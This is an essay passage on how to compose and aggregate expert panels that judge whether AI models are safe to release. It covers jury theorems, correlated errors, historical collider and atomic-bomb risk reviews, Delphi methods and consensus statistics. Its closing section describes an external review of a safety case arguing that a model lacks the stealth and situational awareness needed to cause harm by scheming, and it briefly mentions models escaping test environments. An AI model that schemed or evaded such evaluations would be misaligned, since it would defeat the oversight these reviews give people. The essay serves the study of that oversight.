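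In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. He used the result, Condorcet's jury theorem, to argue that decisions improve as more people take part, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020). The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters' errors must be independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

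Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe to release. A majority of five is right if three, four or all five reviewers are right, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

With 25 reviewers the chance is about 98%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that it keeps rising towards 100% as the panel grows.

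A larger panel does worse, however, if its members are wrong more often than they are right. Suppose all the reviewers fear losing access to the company, and this pressure cuts their accuracy to 45%. The majority on a panel of five is then right 41% of the time, and on a panel of 25 only 31%, so the company would get a better answer from a single reviewer.

Reviewers may not be right more than half the time on a hard question. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that, without evidence about the voters, the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold unless the votes of better reasoners count for more. A panel could test its members on old cases with known answers, though few such cases exist yet in AI.

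Better reviewers can also substitute for more reviewers, a trade-off that *More, better or different?* (2024) examines. A majority of five people who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time, about the same as a majority of 13 who are each right 70% of the time. Giving a panel of five an extra two weeks with the evidence may therefore help more than adding eight members.

A board also needs to know how close the vote was. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before they vote, the majority has a 94% chance of being right, but that falls to about 85% if they split eight to six. Opposing votes cancel out, so an eight-to-six majority is only as likely to be right as two advisers who agree.

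Majority rule is also a poor way to decide on a release that could be dangerous. It makes the fewest mistakes when both answers are equally likely beforehand, but a board may care much more about one kind of mistake. Suppose that 5% of models are unsafe, that reviewers are right 70% of the time about safe and unsafe models alike, and that the board will accept at most a 1% chance that a released model is unsafe. After a three-to-two vote for release, the chance that the model is unsafe is still 2.2%. A four-to-one vote cuts it to 0.4%. A panel of five should therefore need four votes to approve a release.

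### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers rarely make independent errors, because they read the same documents, trained at the same universities and talk to one another. The correlation of their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same ones.

Suppose each of n reviewers estimates the chance of an accident, and their errors have the same variance (a measure of spread), σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/n. If every pair of reviewers has correlation r, it is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise:

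effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Reviewers | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |

If r is the correlation between reviewers' errors, the effective number of independent reviewers can never exceed 1/r, however many people join. At r = 0.5, a company that expanded its panel from six to 50 would gain only about a quarter of an independent reviewer. Choosing six people whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would help far more.

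AI reviewers can have the same problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem* cites a 2026 study of evaluation panels made up of language models, titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula above, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if r is about 0.44. METR and Redwood had AI agents do much of their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, and running more copies of the same agent would probably have added little.

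The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to votes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that panels with the same correlation can have very different chances of a correct majority. For example, 25 reviewers might each be right 70% of the time, with r = 0.1. If the correlation arises because they all copy the chair in one case out of ten and otherwise judge independently, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If it arises because half the cases are easy (each reviewer is right 84.5% of the time) and half are hard (55.5%), the majority is right only about 86% of the time.

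Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a company leaves a failed test out of its briefing, and reviewers therefore underestimate the chance of an accident by four percentage points on average. Their individual estimates also vary, with a standard deviation of six points. One reviewer's typical error is √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 points. Averaging 50 otherwise independent reviewers cuts it to 4.1 points, but even a million reviewers couldn't cut it below four. Someone would have to find the missing test to remove the remaining error.

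### The chance that someone finds a flaw

A single reviewer who finds a missing test can change the decision even if everyone else overlooked it. If each of n reviewers independently has a chance q of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

More reviewers also mean more people who could leak a secret, and the same formula gives the chance of at least one leak. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw and a 0.5% chance of leaking.

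| Reviewers | Someone finds the flaw | Someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 46% | 6% |
| 25 | 72% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

How many reviewers to admit depends on how much damage a missed flaw or a leak would do. Suppose the flaw is certainly there, and missing it would do as much damage as a leak. The fiftieth reviewer adds 0.40 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and 0.39 points to the chance of a leak. The fifty-first adds slightly more to the chance of a leak than to the chance of finding the flaw, so the group should have 50 reviewers. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, but missing it would do 100 times as much damage as a leak, the group should have about 100.

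These figures depend on the reviewers acting independently, and people with the same training may all miss the same flaw. Suppose each computer scientist has a 10% chance of spotting a coding flaw but never spots a statistical one, and the reverse is true of statisticians. If half the flaws are of each type, every reviewer still spots 5% of flaws on average. But 50 computer scientists would find only about 50% of the flaws, because they would miss every statistical one, while a group of 25 computer scientists and 25 statisticians would find 93%.

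Reviewers can also find more flaws by dividing up the documents. A reviewer may have only a 5% chance of spotting a given flaw because they have time to read a tenth of the documents and notice half the flaws in what they read. If six reviewers each choose a tenth at random, they find a given flaw 26% of the time. If they divide the documents without overlap, they find it 30% of the time. Fifty reviewers could assign five readers to each page and find 97% of flaws, compared with 92% if they chose at random. The five readers would still need to record their findings separately, or the first reader's opinion could sway the others.

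Leaks aren't independent either, since one stolen password to a shared system could expose everyone's notes. The damage also depends on what each person has seen. If six of the 50 reviewers see the most dangerous material and the other 44 see only edited versions, the chance that someone leaks that material stays at 3%. This is the practical appeal of Kokotajlo's proposal to let ten thousand researchers test models without seeing the training records.

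Large groups have other drawbacks. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of reporting a serious flaw that isn't there. With six reviewers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11%, and with 50 it is 64%. Someone has to investigate every false alarm, and a company that has just dismissed ten of them may not take the eleventh report seriously. Members of a large group may also put in less effort because they expect a colleague to check the difficult part. And 50 people can't easily hold a discussion, so a few confident speakers may end up making the decision for everyone.

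### Which differences matter?

Two reviewers are useful to each other if the same event is unlikely to mislead both. Reviewers who differ in age or personality may still be misled together if they rely on the same company briefing.

Choosing reviewers with different employers or funders removes a shared incentive. If one company can end the contracts of everyone on a panel, it can push all their errors in the same direction, which is how accuracy could fall to 45%. Reviewers at separate organisations still share an incentive if those organisations have the same donor. If METR and a second evaluator had the same main funders, an AI company would still get two reviews, but the second wouldn't resolve a critic's concern that the funders influence the findings.

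Reviewers' disciplines and methods affect what they notice. A security engineer may try to break out of a test environment, while a statistician checks whether 200 test runs can support the company's claim. Someone who interviews staff may learn that a team never ran the test. Method probably matters more than discipline, because a physicist and a computer scientist who read the same safety case can be misled by the same false statement in it.

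People with different prior views look for different evidence. A reviewer who expects AI to cause a catastrophe will search harder for signs of deception in a model, and a sceptic will search harder for mundane explanations of those signs. The two are most useful to each other if they write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

The benefit of including reviewers of different nationalities is harder to assess. A foreign reviewer is less exposed to pressure from the company's home government, but a panel drawn from many countries may still depend on one country's technology and money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each joint test also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only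 African member, designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In a well-known 2004 argument for diverse groups, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each solver had a different rule for how far ahead to look. When one got stuck, the next took over from the same spot. Groups of randomly chosen solvers tended to beat groups of the best individual solvers, because the best ones used similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

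Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and that whenever one solver gets stuck short of it, another can improve on that solver's answer. The solvers are drawn from a very large pool with many copies of each type, so the group of top performers consists of copies of the best solver, while the random group includes every type it needs.

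Critics object that these assumptions decide the result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was trivial and that people had misused it to draw conclusions about society. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives counterexamples in which the result fails when some of the assumptions are dropped, and rejects Page's reply to Thompson. It also proves the opposite, that "ability trumps diversity", under revised assumptions meant to make the comparison fairer.

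The critics are right that the theorem doesn't show that a random group of people would review a frontier model better than experts. The theorem assumes that everyone in the group can improve on some answers, and an untrained reviewer may be unable to improve on any. The simulation still illustrates how ten excellent people can get stuck on the same answer, which is a real risk if an AI company picks its ten reviewers by the same test of skill.

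Another of Page's results, the diversity prediction theorem, shows the limits more clearly. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 8% and two reviewers guess 4% and 16%. Their squared errors are 16 and 64, which average 40. The variance of their guesses is 36, so the group's squared error is 4, which matches its average guess of 10% being two percentage points too high.

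If a third reviewer guesses 50%, the group becomes much more diverse, but its average rises to 23% and its error to 15 points, because the added diversity doesn't make up for the new reviewer's error. A panel should look for people who are good at the task and likely to make different mistakes, rather than for disagreement alone.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Small groups with close ties to a project have judged catastrophic risks before. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer brought a few physicists to Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread around the world.

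Bethe soon concluded that an atomic bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere, and Konopinski and Teller later worked on a fuller analysis. The night before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). The formal report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test.

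The group was right, even though everyone in it worked for the project. The question was narrow, and the physicists understood the relevant reactions fairly well. They also had a useful difference of opinion. Teller had taken the danger seriously enough to raise it, so when he co-wrote the report that rejected it, his conclusion carried more weight than one from someone who had never been worried.

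There is less evidence that the reviewers communicated the risk well. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for this number in the 1946 report. Bethe told him in 2000, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large. The report described its argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended more work.

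One correct answer is weak evidence of how often such groups are right. The scientists who underestimated the yield of the 1954 Bikini test also came from a small, secret community of bomb designers. Outsiders had no chance to correct either calculation before the explosion.

### Brookhaven's collider

The particle collider reviews were public, so outsiders could find mistakes in them. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself.

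*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. None of them was a risk analyst, and one, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote a separate review. A finding of danger could have hurt CERN, which planned similar experiments, but a delay at Brookhaven might have helped it as a rival.

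Both groups used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years. If such collisions easily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. The CERN theorists made a similar argument from the observed rate of exploding stars, and calculated that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

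Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out to them in January 2000 that this didn't follow. A limit of 1 in 50 million over ten years is 1 in 500 million per year. Over 500 million years it would allow one catastrophe on average, so the Earth could well be destroyed within that time. The Brookhaven group had made a similar mistake when it described the CERN limit as 100 million times stricter than safety required. A limit 100 million times weaker would allow near-certain destruction within the planned ten years.

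The Brookhaven group's own most cautious calculation gave an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe, which the group said still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the group had taken the Moon's survival as overwhelming evidence of safety, because cosmic rays should have destroyed the Moon about 10,000 times over if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain. But the Moon's survival rules out only a high chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving.

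Seven specialists in two organisations had therefore been reassured by a limit that ruled out only near-certain disaster. On this point they counted as far fewer than seven independent reviewers. A risk analyst would probably have asked how small a chance was acceptable before deciding that 1 in 10,000 was comfortable. Kent took British rules on radioactive waste as a guide and calculated that a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about one in a million billion per year.

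Jaffe, Busza and colleagues responded to critics in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the Brookhaven review. They removed the reassuring descriptions and stated that they weren't trying to set an acceptable limit. They relied mainly on theory, which they said firmly excluded a disaster unless several independent and robust arguments were all wrong. They also pointed out that no limit holds if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. Applied to his group's limit, that calculation gives as many as 120 expected deaths.

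Jaffe and colleagues' appeal to theory may well be sound, and Kent didn't dispute it. But he noted that the cosmic-ray limits also depended on theoretical assumptions, so the two lines of argument weren't fully independent. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had found further gaps in those limits. He also objected that the American government had relied partly on the original review when it authorised the collider, and that Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

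Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, criticised the reviewers' motives more directly in 2000. In passages quoted in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, he wrote that the reports seemed biased towards calming fears. Many colleagues he had spoken to privately seemed to him more worried about public relations than complete objectivity. He thanked several people for their help without naming them, to avoid linking them to his views. If doubters will speak only in private, a count of public opinions will overstate agreement among physicists.

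*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes another mistake, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom realised that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because we could only ever observe a planet that had survived. People on a lucky planet in a dangerous universe would see much the same thing. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but finding the mistake took help from someone outside physics.

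Kent had possible conflicts of interest too. He thanked CERN for financial support, and he belonged to the same discipline as the people he criticised. He differed from them in that neither laboratory had asked him to show that the collider was safe. He found the mistake within about three months because the reviewers had published their calculations.

### CERN's layers of review

CERN faced similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), mainly whether it could create tiny black holes. A six-member panel reported in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once. CERN described the panel as independent, though one member worked at CERN. In 2004 two physicists, one of whom had helped establish the theory of evaporation, wrote that it was still an open question whether real black holes evaporate.

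CERN's management then commissioned a new review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that black holes from the collider presented "no conceivable danger". Four of the five authors gave CERN's theory division as their address. They still expected black holes to evaporate, but also considered what would happen if the black holes didn't. They relied here on a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued that if cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, dense stars would already have collapsed. Mangano was also one of the five reviewers. A CERN policy committee of five scientists then endorsed the work and called it proof.

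Eleven people signed one or more of these documents, but the safety group's conclusions on black holes were based entirely on the Giddings and Mangano paper, as the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga noted in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). If that paper contained a serious error, the other nine people would have protected the public only if they had checked the calculations themselves. *The Black Hole Case* adds that the wording grew more confident at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found no conceivable danger, and the committee excluded any possibility of danger.

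Plaga argued that some black holes might grow faster than Giddings and Mangano had assumed, and that smaller ones might pass through the stars they relied on. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), saying his first scenario was inconsistent. *The Black Hole Case* found no reply to his second argument. Plaga may have been wrong on both points, but the exchange shows how few people had the training and the motive to check the paper closely.

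Ord and colleagues explain why that matters so much when experts claim that a risk is tiny. The chance of a catastrophe X depends on whether the safety argument A is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X given A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but no human calculation is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

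Ord and colleagues argued that although any argument could be flawed, this doesn't rule out every action, because most actions, such as dropping a pencil, have no plausible way of destroying the world and are as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. They also accepted that a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. But if both depend on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000. They praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, but still wanted an interdisciplinary group to do more work before the LHC started.

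Both colliders ran without a disaster, so the reviewers' main conclusion was probably right. The critics mostly showed that the reviewers had less reason to be confident than they thought. The difference between being right and having good reasons matters more for AI, because reviewers can't point to billions of years of natural experiments and some systems have already done damage.

### A small panel and a larger search

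A panel of about nine people seems large enough if its members have different employers, funders and disciplines. If their errors correlate at r = 0.1, nine reviewers would be equivalent to five independent ones, and expanding the panel to 50 would add the equivalent of only three and a half more. At r = 0.5, extra members would add almost nothing, and the panel should replace some of its existing members instead. Each member should write down a verdict before the discussion starts, because talking first would make their errors more alike.

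The search for flaws needs far more people, perhaps 50 or more, but most of them needn't see the most dangerous material. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team of experts argue that a disaster is possible while another tries to make an objective assessment, with the two teams criticising each other repeatedly. They consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many errors. For an AI company's safety case, at least one team should therefore rerun the most important tests from scratch, with its own code and questions.

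## How can agreement and disagreement among reviewers be measured?

Nine reviewers can each record a verdict before any discussion, but the board still needs a way to combine them. If it learns only that seven of the nine approved a model, it doesn't know whether they answered the same question, how sure they were, or whether the two objectors found the same flaw. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1940s, mostly in forecasting and medicine. In their procedures, reviewers usually answer a precise question privately, discuss their answers, and then answer privately again. The organizers then publish the full distribution of answers with the reasons.

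### A question that someone can check

Reviewers asked "Is the model safe?" can give opposite answers without disagreeing, because one may be thinking of bad medical advice and another of an agent that escapes its test environment. A better question would specify the harm, the period and the conditions: "If the company keeps every safeguard in its safety case, what is the chance that, in the year after release, this model contributes materially to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage?"

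Two reviewers who both put the chance of harm at 2% may still disagree about the release, because one finds that risk acceptable and the other doesn't. The panel should separately ask each member for the highest chance they would accept, so that a dispute about values isn't mistaken for one about evidence.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks and encountered both kinds of ambiguity. They called an outcome catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the harms at these thresholds may not be equally bad. Their scale had no suitable category for the welfare of AI systems. Several experts said their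 ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a view of how important the risk was.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and forecasters who answer questions about AI every few months, words its questions more precisely. It asked members when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. With looser wording, the forecasters could have argued for years about who was right.

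Readers can also misinterpret a precise question. The institute had earlier asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. The average answer for "rapid progress" was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim, and later corrected the wording.

### Two rounds of private answers

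The American research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how their answers compare with everyone else's, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the others. The organisers stop after a planned number of rounds or when the answers stop changing. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) advises against continuing until everyone agrees, because that can force a consensus and hide real differences.

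Delphi has done fairly well in trials. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of these trials used students and questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence of how well Delphi works for specialists judging a new technology.

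In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi for medicine. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the process. Each doctor rates a treatment at home on a scale from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). The panel then meets for a day or two, talks mainly about the ratings that differ, and rates everything again individually. The doctors don't have to agree, but the moderator tries to find out whether a difference is real or comes from tiredness or misunderstanding. If the doctors have different grades of "mild angina" in mind, the moderator splits the question in two. A panel reviewing an AI model might similarly discover that half its members had assumed the model would have internet access.

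The IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more careful way to collect numerical estimates. Each person gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. They discuss the results and revise their answers privately, and the organisers average the revised answers. In a test published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups to predict 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and the second round improved accuracy further. However, the correct answers about the reef were available fairly soon, and a panel on AI disasters may never get them.

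Averaging gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a good one. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight people by tested accuracy. Experts first take a test to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. An expert whose ranges miss five answers out of ten is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

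Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies, using most of the test questions in each to set the weights and the rest to score them. On a combined score for calibration and precision, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as equal weights were better calibrated on the questions held back.

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real question, and AI has had few disasters to base them on. A panel could ask its members to predict a model's scores on unpublished tests, but skill at that may not carry over to predicting accidents. Such a test also wouldn't expose a conflict of interest, because a shareholder has no reason to slant an answer about another company's old model. Khodyakov and colleagues report that researchers generally advise against weighting experts unequally without clear evidence that doing so works on similar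 tasks.

Serious discussion doesn't always bring people closer to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. A review panel this divided should end the discussion and report the disagreement.

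### Two panels with the same median

Suppose nine reviewers rate the statement "the company should release this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The table compares two invented panels after their final round.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 |
| Share rating 7 or higher | 100% | 67% |
| Median | 8 | 8 |
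| Mean | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Disagreement by RAND's counting rule | No | Yes |
| RAND/UCLA disagreement index | 0.09 | 0.79 |

A board that saw only the medians would think the panels had reached the same verdict. The share in favour distinguishes them, but it depends on the cutoff chosen for approval, and it treats a 7 like a 9. The standard deviation also distinguishes them, but it doesn't show whether a panel is split into opposing camps. Nine ratings spread evenly from 1 to 9 contain no such camps, yet their standard deviation is 2.7, close to panel B's.

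Under RAND's traditional rule, a nine-person panel disagrees if at least three members give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give one from 7 to 9. Panel B meets this definition, with three low ratings and six high ones. The rule is easy to explain, but a one-point change in a single rating can reverse the result. If the person who chose 3 had chosen 4, Panel B would no longer count as disagreeing. Larger panels also need a different threshold.

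Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore developed a smoother measure, which Fitch and colleagues set out in the manual. It starts with the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, P30 and P70. The gap between them is the interpercentile range (IPR). The gap needed for disagreement (IPRAS) is larger when the ratings are lopsided:

IPR = P70 − P30

IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P30 + P70)/2|

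disagreement index = IPR / IPRAS

By the manual's test, a panel disagrees if its IPR exceeds its IPRAS. *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management of burn inhalation injury* divides the IPR by the IPRAS, as here, and treats an index of 1 or more as disagreement. For panel B, the spreadsheet method the manual uses gives a P30 of 4.6 and a P70 of 8, so the IPR is 3.4. The midpoint of the two percentiles is 6.3, which is 1.3 away from 5, so the IPRAS is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 4.3. The index is 3.4/4.3 = 0.79, so panel B does not disagree by this measure.

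Fitch and colleagues found such conflicts in their first test, where the count and the index gave different answers for 96 of 5,566 sets of ratings. In 21 of those, as in panel B, only the count showed disagreement. They question whether a panel with most of its ratings at one end really disagrees, and give the example of 12 doctors who split eight to four. Not counting that split as disagreement may be fair when classifying medical treatments, but a board about to release a model it can't recall should want to know that a third of its reviewers strongly oppose the release.

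On a panel of nine, the index also depends only on the third, fourth, sixth and seventh ratings in order of size. If panel B's 3 became a 2, the index would rise to 1.04 and the panel would be classed as disagreeing, but if its two 2s became 1s instead, the index wouldn't change. A panel with ratings of 1, 1, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 would pass both tests, even though two of its members are at the opposite end of the scale from the other seven. The index is helpful to a chair deciding which of 200 questions to discuss, but for a single release decision, the board should see all nine ratings.

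Fleiss' kappa, another common statistic, measures how consistently a group classifies many cases. It compares how often pairs of reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance, given the overall mix of verdicts:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose six reviewers judge 20 models and split five to one every time, so that 67% of pairs agree. If the majority approves ten models and rejects ten, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.33. If the majority approves all 20, chance agreement is 72% and kappa falls to −0.20, which means less agreement than chance would produce. Panels that approve most models could therefore get a low kappa even if their reviewers agree as often as those on other panels. The standard version also treats scores of 1 and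 9 as no further apart than scores of 8 and 9, and it is useless for a single decision.

Khodyakov and colleagues describe a test of five types of consensus measure, in which the panel had reached consensus on almost every question or on none, depending on the measure. A company that chose its measure after seeing the ratings could report nearly any result, so the review panel has to choose the measure beforehand.

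### How little six votes prove

If six reviewers are drawn at random from all qualified experts and all six approve a model, that result is compatible with as little as 54% support among those experts. If a share p of the experts would approve, the chance that all six reviewers do is p⁶. At p = 0.54 that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The lower end reaches 90% with about 35 unanimous approvals and 93% with 50.

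The calculation changes when the field is very small. If only 20 people in the world were qualified, a panel of six would be a large part of the field, and a unanimous vote would put the lower limit at 13 of the 20 agreeing, or 65%. The dispute about AI reviewers is partly over who counts as qualified, so the panel should define that group before anyone calculates a percentage of it.

These limits assume that the reviewers were chosen at random. An AI company that invites six evaluators it already trusts could collect six approvals even if most experts objected, and no formula corrects for that. Even a perfect sample would only show what experts think, and they may all make the same error, as reviewers who read the same documents often do.

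### Reviewers with and without conflicts

An even split among reviewers can hide a difference between those with ties to the company and those without. Suppose 26 people review a model and 13 approve it. Those 13 could include all six reviewers with ties but only seven of the 20 without.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this unlikely if ties made no difference. If the 13 approvals and 13 rejections were shuffled like cards and six were dealt to the affiliated reviewers, the chance that all six would be approvals is 1,716/230,230, or about 0.75%. The chance that all six would be rejections is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.015. That is fairly strong evidence against luck, but it depends on very few people. If one affiliated reviewer had voted the other way, p would have been about 0.065.

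The test can't show what caused the gap. Money or loyalty may have swayed the six, or the company may have recruited people who already liked its approach. The six may also have seen internal evidence that would have persuaded the other 20. The test also assumes that everyone judged separately, so it exaggerates the strength of the evidence if the six are colleagues who agreed on their answer together.

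When affiliated reviewers vote differently from the others, the chair can narrow down the causes by giving both groups the same documents and asking them to vote again. If the gap closes, the cause was probably unequal access to the documents. If it doesn't, the chair could ask both groups to rate each step of the company's argument and look for a step that only the affiliated reviewers accept. Medical panels already separate their results by expertise. The burn-injury panel recalculated its results on breathing tubes and ventilation using only its ten anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors, because the plastic surgeons reported limited expertise in those areas.

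Finding no gap between the votes of reviewers with and without conflicts of interest would prove much less than finding one. In the drug votes, the gap between reviewers with and without ties to the sponsor was about ten percentage points. To reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60%, a study would need nearly 400 reviewers in each group, many times more than any AI review has had. Panels could publish their votes in a common format so that researchers could combine them after a few years.

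### Finding the step in dispute

Reviewers who disagree about a conclusion often agree about most of the argument. A safety case sets out each step of the argument, which helps them find the part they dispute. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with the company, though it could comment on a draft.

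DeepMind's argument starts from the theory that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as good at stealth as the best humans and had basic situational awareness, meaning it could use information about itself and its circumstances. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

The six reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before any group discussion. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for faults in every step, and criticised each other's work. They attached each objection to a particular step.

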